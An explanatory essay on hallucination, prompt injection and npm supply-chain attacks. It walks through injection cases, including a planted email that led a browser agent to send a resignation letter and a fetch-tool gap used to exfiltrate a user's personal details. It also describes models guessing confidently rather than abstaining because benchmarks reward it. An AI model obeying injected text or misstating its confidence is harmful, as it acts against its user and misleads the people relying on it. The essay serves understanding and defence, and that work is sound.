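# Hallucination, Prompt Injection and Software Supply-Chain Risk: Why Three Problems of LLM Security Persist

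## Three security problems and what it would mean to solve them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing to predict which words come next, and the resulting model can answer questions, summarise documents and write working software. Companies have built such models into chatbots, web browsers, office programs and programming tools. These systems share three weaknesses that years of work have reduced but not removed: the models state falsehoods confidently, they follow instructions that attackers plant in the text they process, and the software around them depends on code, models and data from third parties.

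The three have different causes. People who call one of them solved, or insoluble, also often mean different things by the word.

### From text to action

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The text the model works from is called its context. It includes the user's question, the answer so far and usually a lot of text that the user never sees.

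Much of that unseen text comes from the developer of the application. In *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) gives the example of a translation service. The service's developer writes a prompt asking the model to translate the following text into French, and the service's code pastes the customer's text underneath. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, with no hard boundary between the developer's words and the customer's. If the customer's text asks for something other than a translation, the model may well produce that instead. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

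A language model outputs only text, which an application turns into action by giving the model tools. A tool is ordinary code that runs when the model's output takes an agreed form, such as a line naming a mail function, an address and a message. The code sends the mail and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A language model connected to tools is called an agent. The browser agent described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) views web pages, clicks and types as its user would. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a developer's machine.

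Developers usually put some check between the output and the action. The simplest is to ask the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the permission requests Claude Code showed them. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but a rate that high suggests many people had stopped reading them.

### Who causes each failure

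A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as true when nobody has attacked the model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers train models would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

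Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider supplies text that the model takes as an instruction. OpenAI found an example using an automated attacker it had built to test its own browser agent. The attacker put an email in a user's inbox with directions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

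Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's automated attacker could test drafts on a simulation of the agent and read the agent's reasoning before settling on a final version. But the final text reached the agent as an email, which anyone can send without direct access to the agent. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the text reaches the model through content it reads, such as an email or a web page. An early paper on it, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), started from the observation that people had until then assumed the user wrote the prompts.

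Such text now appears on the public web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month and found both pranks, such as an instruction to "Tweet like a bird", and attempts to steal passwords or delete files. The malicious kind rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this relative figure doesn't show how common these pages are. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint also observed that the damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can send email or make payments is a more attractive target than one that only summarises pages.

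In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker reaches victims through something they install or load from others. Programmers usually use packages, which are ready-made bundles of code, from a public store called a registry, such as npm for JavaScript. Each package has a maintainer who publishes new versions, which many projects fetch automatically.

On 19 May 2026 attackers used this arrangement to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages within an hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. They worked through a single maintainer's hijacked account. One of the packages, which draws charts on web pages, had about 1.1 million downloads a week, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026). The malicious code collected passwords and access keys, and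 used stolen npm keys to publish infected versions of any other packages the victim maintained. A developer whose project updated itself that day had made no mistake they could have noticed, because the package came from the usual place under the usual name.

The cause of a failure determines what a defender can do about it. Hallucinations occur without an attacker, so the only remedies are better training and better checking. In prompt injection, an attacker needs only somewhere to leave text that the model will read, and may never touch the victim's systems. In a supply-chain compromise, the harmful material gets in because it comes from a supplier the victim had reason to trust.

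### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Many people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, the tricks by which users get a chatbot to say what its developer has forbidden. Willison (2024) complained about the confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attempts to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. Prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only when somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text.

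In a jailbreak the user works against the developer's rules and wants the output. In the resignation case the user was the victim and wanted nothing of the sort. (The translation service sits near the border, since there the customer is also the outsider who supplies the text. What makes it injection is that the customer's words displace the developer's instructions.)

A developer can train a model to refuse requests for instructions for making a weapon, because such a request is objectionable whoever makes it. But sending a resignation letter is an ordinary task that some people will want an agent to do for them. The letter in OpenAI's demonstration was wrong only because the instruction to send it came from someone with no authority to give it, so it contained nothing that a filter for harmful content is designed to detect.

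The term "prompt injection" is still used inconsistently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks, applies it to any case in which prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This definition includes jailbreaking, as the vendor Promptfoo notes in *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*. A statistic about "prompt injection" may therefore count injection in the narrower sense, jailbreaking or both, and the difference matters when comparing two such statistics.

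### Two senses of "solved"

An engineer may call a failure solved when the system's design makes it impossible, whatever the input. David C's example is SQL injection, an older attack that programmers can rule out by keeping commands and data apart. In a second sense, a failure is solved when it has become so rare that people stop worrying about it, as with plane crashes.

All three problems have solutions of the first kind, but the simplest ones remove what people wanted the system for. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Similarly, no outsider can inject instructions into a model that reads only its owner's text, and a program without outside code has no suppliers for an attacker to corrupt. The interesting solutions are partial ones, in which a designer rules out one consequence and keeps most of the system's usefulness.

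OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, is such a case. It limits the network requests that could carry a user's data to an attacker. Willison welcomed it because the limits are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code enforces them however an attacker words the injected text. OpenAI says that injected text can still reach the model, for example in an uploaded file, and distort an answer. The mode also disables some functions, and OpenAI's head of security said that it was not meant for everyone.

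A guarantee of this sort covers only what its rule covers, and designers can get the rule wrong. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude's page-reading tool could open, to stop attackers from smuggling data out in an address. The researcher Ayush Paul found that the rule still allowed links on pages the tool had already fetched, and used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed that route by removing the permission.

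In package registries, too, a valid signature does not show that code is safe. A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a package was built. Attackers who broke into the TanStack project's release process in May 2026 published malicious packages with valid attestations, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). The attestations were valid because the project's own release process had built the packages.

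The best evidence for the second sense comes from Anthropic. The company commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, on Claude Code. The agent ran in "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models. Shortly before, Cat Wu of Anthropic had told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

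This result is strong, but the attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the systems under test. Anthropic itself writes that the method "does not eliminate risk".

Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code in auto mode, running one of the three models tested. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version worked in three of five runs, and two variants worked in three and four of five. Five runs are too few to estimate a general success rate. The attack also does not strictly contradict the earlier result. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. Instead, it ran downloaded code that did something other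 than what it appeared to do, which can still harm the user.

A defence can stop every attack on a test list and still fail against most attacks that aren't on it, which is why a low failure rate is worth less in security than elsewhere. Suppose that a model gets one birthday in a hundred wrong. A company can measure that rate on a sample, expect roughly the same rate among its customers, and decide whether to accept it, because nobody is steering customers towards the questions the model gets wrong. An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make the model fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a hundred emails cost almost nothing. Even this understates the risk, since a real attacker learns from failed attempts and can send the one that works to everyone.

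Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade". He was answering an article in *The Economist* that recommended the methods of Victorian engineers, who built with generous margins because they could not trust their iron. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison objects that this approach does not work for security. Iron in a bridge was poor because of accident or cheating, and extra iron could make up for it because nobody was searching for the weakest girder to exploit, as attackers do with software.

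The objection is right about guarantees, but it can understate the value of making failures rare. OpenAI, which concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", argues that constant testing and retraining makes attacks harder and more expensive, and many attackers do give up when that happens. The realistic alternative to an imperfect check may also be worse. In a study that Anthropic paid for, 1,053 testers each met one plainly dangerous command while working, and 13.6% of them refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Its 11% miss rate is a poor reason to prefer the human check, though it is still too high for systems where one failure could do serious harm, such as a bank's.

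Hallucination is a security problem when someone can profit from predicting which falsehood a model will produce, and attackers have begun to do so. Otherwise it would be an ordinary reliability problem, unlike the other two, and good average performance would be enough.

Most security researchers hold that nobody can prevent prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). They and Cat Wu could both be right, even though her remark sounds like the opposite view, because they are talking about whether prevention is possible and she is talking about frequency. For each of the three problems, we need to establish which failures a designer can rule out, under what conditions and with how much loss of usefulness, and how much is then left to manage.

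## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

Developers train a language model in two stages, and Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination differently for each. Pretraining on a large collection of text produces a base model. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant in post-training, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The explanation for pretraining is a theorem about how often a base model must err, while the one for post-training is a plausible but less certain argument about incentives.

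Even if its training text contains no falsehoods, a base model can state them because it has to go beyond that text. It is supposed to match the probabilities of language in general, including true sentences that the training text lacks. A program could avoid errors by reciting random passages from the error-free text or by always answering "I don't know", but it would fail as a base model because it wouldn't match those probabilities.

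### From writing statements to judging them

The proof compares generating text with a task that looks easier, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. In this task, a classifier labels each of a set of plausible statements as valid or as an error. Half are true statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random.

A language model can do this job without further training, because it assigns a probability to every possible string of text. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of erroneous ones, and write |V| and |E| for how many there are of each. We label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The theorem then relates the model's mistakes as a writer to its mistakes as a judge:

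err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the base model produces a false statement, and m is the share of the Is-It-Valid mixture that the model mislabels. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually tiny. For example, a person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, which the next part explains.

The factor of two comes from the way the mixture is built. Suppose the model gives some falsehood a probability above the threshold, 1/|E|. The model then mislabels that falsehood when classifying statements, but the falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture. The probability that the model produces it when generating text is above 1/|E|, more than twice that share.

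The model can also err by giving true statements too little probability. If it is well calibrated, the total probability it assigns to statements below the threshold roughly matches the share of real text that falls there. At most |V| of those statements are true, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements account for only a little of that total and falsehoods make up the rest.

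A judge can do no better than toss a coin on a fact that nobody could work out from the training text, so m is one half and the bound on err is close to one. This is expected, because a writer who picks one of 365 dates at random is nearly always wrong.

Kalai and colleagues say their bound holds for any system fitted to the distribution of text, whatever its architecture, so the proof doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time. Word-by-word writing can seem to explain hallucination, since a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" can hardly continue without adding a date, but Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time.

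### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. The theorem needs only a weak version of calibration. Let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Then δ is the difference between how often the model's own output falls in A and how often real text does.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Developers adjust the model to reduce its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying all the probabilities in A by some factor, then rescaling so that everything still adds up to one. They show that δ equals the slope of the loss as that factor moves away from one. If δ were not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.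 They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, made its calibration worse.

The theorem therefore constrains some language models more than others. A model that never errs is possible, but when m is large, such a model must have a large δ, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small.

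### Birthdays that appear once

Birthdays are a convenient example because they follow no pattern. A model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to guess any date that was not in its training data.

We can estimate how often a model will have to guess a person's birthday from how many birthdays appear only once in its training text. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once, a share that Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate. If we remove one birthday statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. A new question from the same source is in much the same position as the removed statement, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday was not in the training text. The argument goes back to Alan Turing,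 who used singletons to estimate how much of a population a sample had missed.

The model makes its mistakes on people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. When asked for one of these birthdays, a calibrated model spreads its probability over the possible dates and is nearly always wrong. We use the birthdays that appear exactly once in the text only to estimate how many such questions to expect.

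The full statement has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays W is 364, so the second term costs about half a percentage point. The third matters more. With a hundred million examples it comes to about 1.5 points, and a perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% must err on roughly 18% of questions. With one million examples the guaranteed minimum is below 8%. The round figure of 20% therefore assumes a very large collection. It is nevertheless close to the best that a calibrated model can do, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple algorithm that nearly reaches it, by memorising every date it meets and guessing evenly among the rest.

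The birthday case also shows how a miscalibrated model can avoid errors. Suppose a model gives the right date whenever the training text contained it and answers "I don't know" to the other 20% of questions, while the people who wrote that text always gave a date. All of the model's output has a high probability under the model, but only 80% of real text does, because the model assigns zero probability to the true dates missing from its training text. So δ is 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate and reduces the bound to zero. The model makes no errors because it no longer imitates its training text and answers "I don't know" where the writers would have given a date.

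The singleton rate does not reliably predict a product's error rate. The theorem assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text, which Kalai and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They expect more errors where this assumption fails, although users who asked mainly about well-known facts, such as Einstein's birthday, would see fewer. The theorem also assumes that correct answers are random, but many real facts can be partly inferred from clues, such as a name that often hints at a person's country and generation.

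Collecting more text may not help much either, since new text mentions new people as well as repeating old facts. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), showed that models which predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Its analysis did not include questions or "I don't know" as an answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound guarantees nothing once the training collection is large enough, which leaves open whether enough text could eliminate hallucination. The paper also strengthens the result that some hallucination must occur and adds new lower bounds on the rate.

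### Errors that are not about missing facts

The general theorem also covers mistakes that a model could in principle have avoided. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is one, but in ten trials the model answered two or three. It failed because it receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters, not because it lacked knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

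Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, show the same thing more starkly. They predicted each word from the two before it. For both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so a trigram model must make the same prediction. The first sentence should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so the model is wrong at least half the time across the two. More training text would not help, but a model that used more of the preceding words could easily get both right.

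Some problems, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Others differ too much from anything in the training text. Real training text, unlike the text the theorem assumes, also contains many falsehoods, which models reproduce. The theorem is useful because it connects all these cases to misclassification, whose causes researchers have studied for decades.

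### Why post-training leaves errors in place

A base model that hallucinates about unknown birthdays already has much of the information it needs to avoid doing so. In the idealised case, it puts nearly all its probability on one date if the birthday appeared in its training data, and spreads the probability over 365 dates if it did not. Post-training would only have to make the model say "I don't know" when the probability is spread out. In a talk presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

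The obstacle, in their view, is how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, but one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher on the leaderboard, although most people would rather work with the one that abstains.

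Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from one to ten, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which sometimes accepts a confident wrong answer as correct.

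"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests of language models deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to do and some Indian entrance examinations have done. Each question would state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points.

Suppose that t is 0.75, so that a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper lists the penalty for this threshold as two, but its formula gives three.) If a model is 60% sure of an answer, the expected score for giving it is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. Under ordinary grading, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6. If the model is 90% sure, the expected score is +0.6 even with the penalty, so it should answer. The break-even point is always t, because an answer with probability c of being right has an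 expected score of c − (1−c) × t/(1−t), which is positive only when c is greater than t.

Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question and adding the penalties to the tests developers already compete on. If the threshold is unstated, a model that often abstains will score better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains under others, so there is no way to say which is better overall. Stating it lets a single model adjust when it answers and do well at every threshold. If developers train a model to abstain so that it does well on separate hallucination tests, its scores will fall on all the others.

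This part of the paper is harder to assess than the theorem. Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical", and nobody involved trained a model under the new scoring rule to test it. The mathematics shows that guessing is the best policy if the only goal is a high score on such tests, but not how far developers train their models towards that goal or how much of the remaining hallucination results from it. The paper cites several post-training methods that reduced hallucination while right-or-wrong grading was the norm. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues also say that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, though it still does so. The incentive to guess therefore probably slows progress, but has not prevented it.

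The proposal also depends on models estimating reasonably well how likely they are to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal workings carry signals about whether its answer is accurate, but the GPT-4 measurements suggest that post-training can damage calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time when its estimate is 90% will keep answering questions it should decline, at least until the penalties correct this.

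Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would make mistakes. At a threshold of 0.75, it should answer when it is 80% sure, and one in five of those answers will be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.9, where a wrong answer loses nine points, would prevent many of these errors but also many correct answers. The right balance depends on how much harm an error does, which is different in a hospital than in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect this harm, but they consider that impractical for a general test and accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds.

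Their scheme also counts all errors alike. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one invented from start to finish, because both contain a falsehood. A model can also express doubt in ways other than "I don't know". For Adam Kalai's birthday, it could have answered "some time in autumn", which would have been true and useful.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the theory of computation to reach a stronger-sounding conclusion. They represent the world as a function that assigns exactly one correct answer to every possible question, and a language model as a program that also answers every question. Under their definition, the model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

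The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers all questions and all language models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as different from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as different from model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to that number, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

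The same argument works for a list with only one model on it. So for any language model, whatever its design or training, there is some possible set of truths about which it will be wrong. A model therefore cannot eliminate hallucination by checking its own answers, because the model and its checks together form another model.

The argument's weakness is that the proof starts with a model and then constructs a truth to contradict it. Nobody constructed the facts about birthdays or software packages this way. Xu and colleagues connect the proof to real facts by saying that their formal world is part of the real one, and they give concrete examples, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so any model whose running time grows more slowly than that will fail once the strings are long enough. This is true, but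 few people need such lists, and a model could decline to produce them. They also acknowledge that their paper does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach. Questions about birthdays are within that reach, as are most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

The diagonal argument does not show that hallucination is common, although *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats it and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be right about nearly every question that anyone asks. In the construction just described, model k is certain to be wrong only from question k onwards, and k may be so large that nobody will ever reach that question. The title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the same distinction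 between whether errors exist and how often they occur.

Kalai and colleagues more directly reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, except for base models. They describe a system made of a calculator and a database of questions with known answers. It answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and returns "I don't know" for anything it can't look up or calculate. If the stored answers are correct, this system never hallucinates.

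Xu and colleagues would disagree with this less than their paper's title suggests. They grant that a model that never answers states no falsehoods, and they note that their theorem for individual models does not apply when a system receives outside knowledge, for example from a database or a search engine. They conclude that language models without such aids or human control should not make safety-critical decisions automatically. Both papers allow for a system that avoids falsehoods by drawing on a trusted source and declining to answer otherwise.

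But the calculator with its database is hardly a language model. It cannot summarise a report or write a program, because its database does not contain the right output for such a request. Other theoretical work suggests that this loss is typical. According to results that Kalai and colleagues cite from Kleinberg and Mullainathan and from Kalavasis and colleagues, for many classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also studies such limits. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) presents hallucination as a result of using limited storage as efficiently as possible when testing whether an item belongs to a set.

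The proofs leave open how many useful answers an assistant would have to give up to reach an acceptable error rate. That depends on what people ask, what the model has learned and how well it can distinguish that knowledge from guesses.

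## How far hallucination can be reduced, and the harm it does in security work

An error rate means little unless we also know how many questions the model answered correctly and how many it declined. In a 2025 summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compared two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on 22%, so a ranking by correct answers would put o4-mini ahead. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

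Both models are now obsolete, but current ones differ in much the same way.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can teach a model to abstain by testing it on many questions with known answers and rewarding it during post-training for declining the ones it tends to get wrong. Once the model is in use, nothing outside it checks its answers. It declines the questions it has learned to treat as doubtful, so its remaining errors are the ones it is confident about.

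*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong guesses. It originally had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. This is the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the confidence threshold set at one half.

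The first two rows of the table below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, and the third comes from results the company published on the earlier question set. The company gives only some of the figures for each model, and the rest are calculated from those. The last row comes from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's report on its own tests of the model, which hugobowne reproduces in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic used ECLeKTic, a deliberately hard set of questions in 12 languages, taken from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language.

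| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or answered in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience, earlier questions | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ECLeKTic | 33% | 12% | 55% |

(The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding. GPT-5.5 had the easier questions, since version 1.1 dropped those that had stopped distinguishing between models.)

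Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but about one in four of the answers it gives is wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If only right answers count, Fable leads 68 points to 59. If each error loses one point, Carbon leads 54 to 46. At a threshold of 0.75, where each error loses three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. A model told about the heavier penalty might abstain more, so the last comparison is weak evidence of what Fable could do under different instructions.

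Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Fable's rate is about 69%, although it answered only 22% of all the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right. In an earlier edition, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it could not answer.

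Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net result is slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though the difference is within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 therefore seems to answer more often without being better at distinguishing the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

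OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's in conversations where users had flagged a hallucination. But as thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5*, this choice of conversations favours any new model, because the old model had already failed on them.

### Retrieving documents

Retrieval searches the web or a database and adds the results to the model's context, so the model can copy a fact such as a birthday instead of recalling it. For short questions with one answer, this nearly solves the problem. GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and since about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong, there was little room for improvement.

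Results differ for longer answers. In *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked follow-up questions, and the model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim. For questions outside programming, an automated judge looked up each source, reading the full text where necessary, and checked whether it existed and supported the claim.

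The best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed on about 30% of its claims, compared with about 60% without web search. These rates cover only the claims the model made, not its abstentions. A true claim also counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, so the rates are higher than the share of false statements. Fan and colleagues chose obscure topics, and Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5, so 30% is not an estimate of the failure rate in everyday use in late 2026.

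The errors that remain are often false claims attached to a real source. In one example, a model described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it, but that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. A reader who opened the citation without reading the paper would find the right source and be reassured.

Errors also accumulated over a conversation, because models built on their own earlier mistakes. Letting a model reason before answering reduced hallucination, but more reasoning did not always reduce it further. Retrieval also exposes the model to indirect prompt injection.

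### Checking claims with a second model

Another remedy is to check an answer's claims against evidence, as the judge in HalluHard does. It splits the answer into separate claims and searches for evidence up to five times per claim. A model then decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

To test the judge, two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers by hand. The judge agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the source was right, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. On that second question, the postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. On this small sample, the judge was nearly as reliable as a careful reader, at a small fraction of the cost. The mistakes it misses will tend to be misreadings of a source, which retrieval also leaves behind.

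A second model that has no documents to consult cannot check the first model's claims against a source. It probably learned from much of the same text, including the same misconceptions, so it may agree with a false claim. Asking the first model to check itself has the same weakness.

### Running or proving the output

Running a generated program checks part of it automatically. Fan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of invention in code: a command that installs a nonexistent package, a line that loads a missing package or function, and a call that uses a missing function or a made-up option. Most of these cause an error message as soon as the line runs. Invented package names are still common. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found them in between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions across five recent models. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these names so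 that the error message never appears.

Suppose a model writes a program that should refuse connections to servers with forged certificates, but the program calls a checking function that doesn't exist. If the program fails at that call the first time somebody runs it, the mistake does little harm. But the call may be in code that rarely runs, such as the code that handles a failed connection.

An invented option can be worse, because many JavaScript functions ignore options they don't recognise. The program then runs normally without making the check. A test that only connects to a good server would still pass, so the developer also has to test that the program refuses a bad one.

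Formal verification goes further than testing. A developer writes a specification of exactly what the program must do, and a checking program verifies a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A language model can write the proof, because the checker rejects any false step. But the specification itself can be wrong. A proof that a door opens only for people on a list doesn't show that the right people are on the list. Most software has no such specification, because writing one takes a lot of skilled work.

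### False vulnerability reports

In 2025 the maintainers of curl, software that transfers data over the internet, had to check by hand plausible claims that other people could produce with little effort. The maintainers estimate that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to cars.

From 2019 the curl project paid people who reported security flaws. In the first five and a half years it received 477 reports, of which 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described no real problem. The useless reports rarely took more than a few minutes to dismiss. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the share of real vulnerabilities then fell below 5% in 2025. In the middle of that year he estimated that about 20% of submissions were "AI slop", his term for reports that people had generated with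 a language model and evidently not checked. The other reports got worse too, and he suspected that AI had misled many of the people who wrote them.

Some reports contained made-up function names, according to a summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Others were about strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. Careless use of strcpy has caused many real vulnerabilities, so a report about it sounds convincing even if the program has already checked the length. In the post *no strcpy either*, Stenberg compares the function to "a honey pot for generating hallucinated vulnerability claims". Curl has since banned strcpy from its code, mainly to keep each length check next to the copying it protects. He expected the false reports to continue, but about other things.

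Three or four members of the security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, so a single false report could take up one and a half to twelve hours of work. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. A reporter needed only a few minutes to file a report and could earn hundreds or thousands of dollars if the claim was true.

Stenberg tried several ways to discourage such reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned some submitters, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards.

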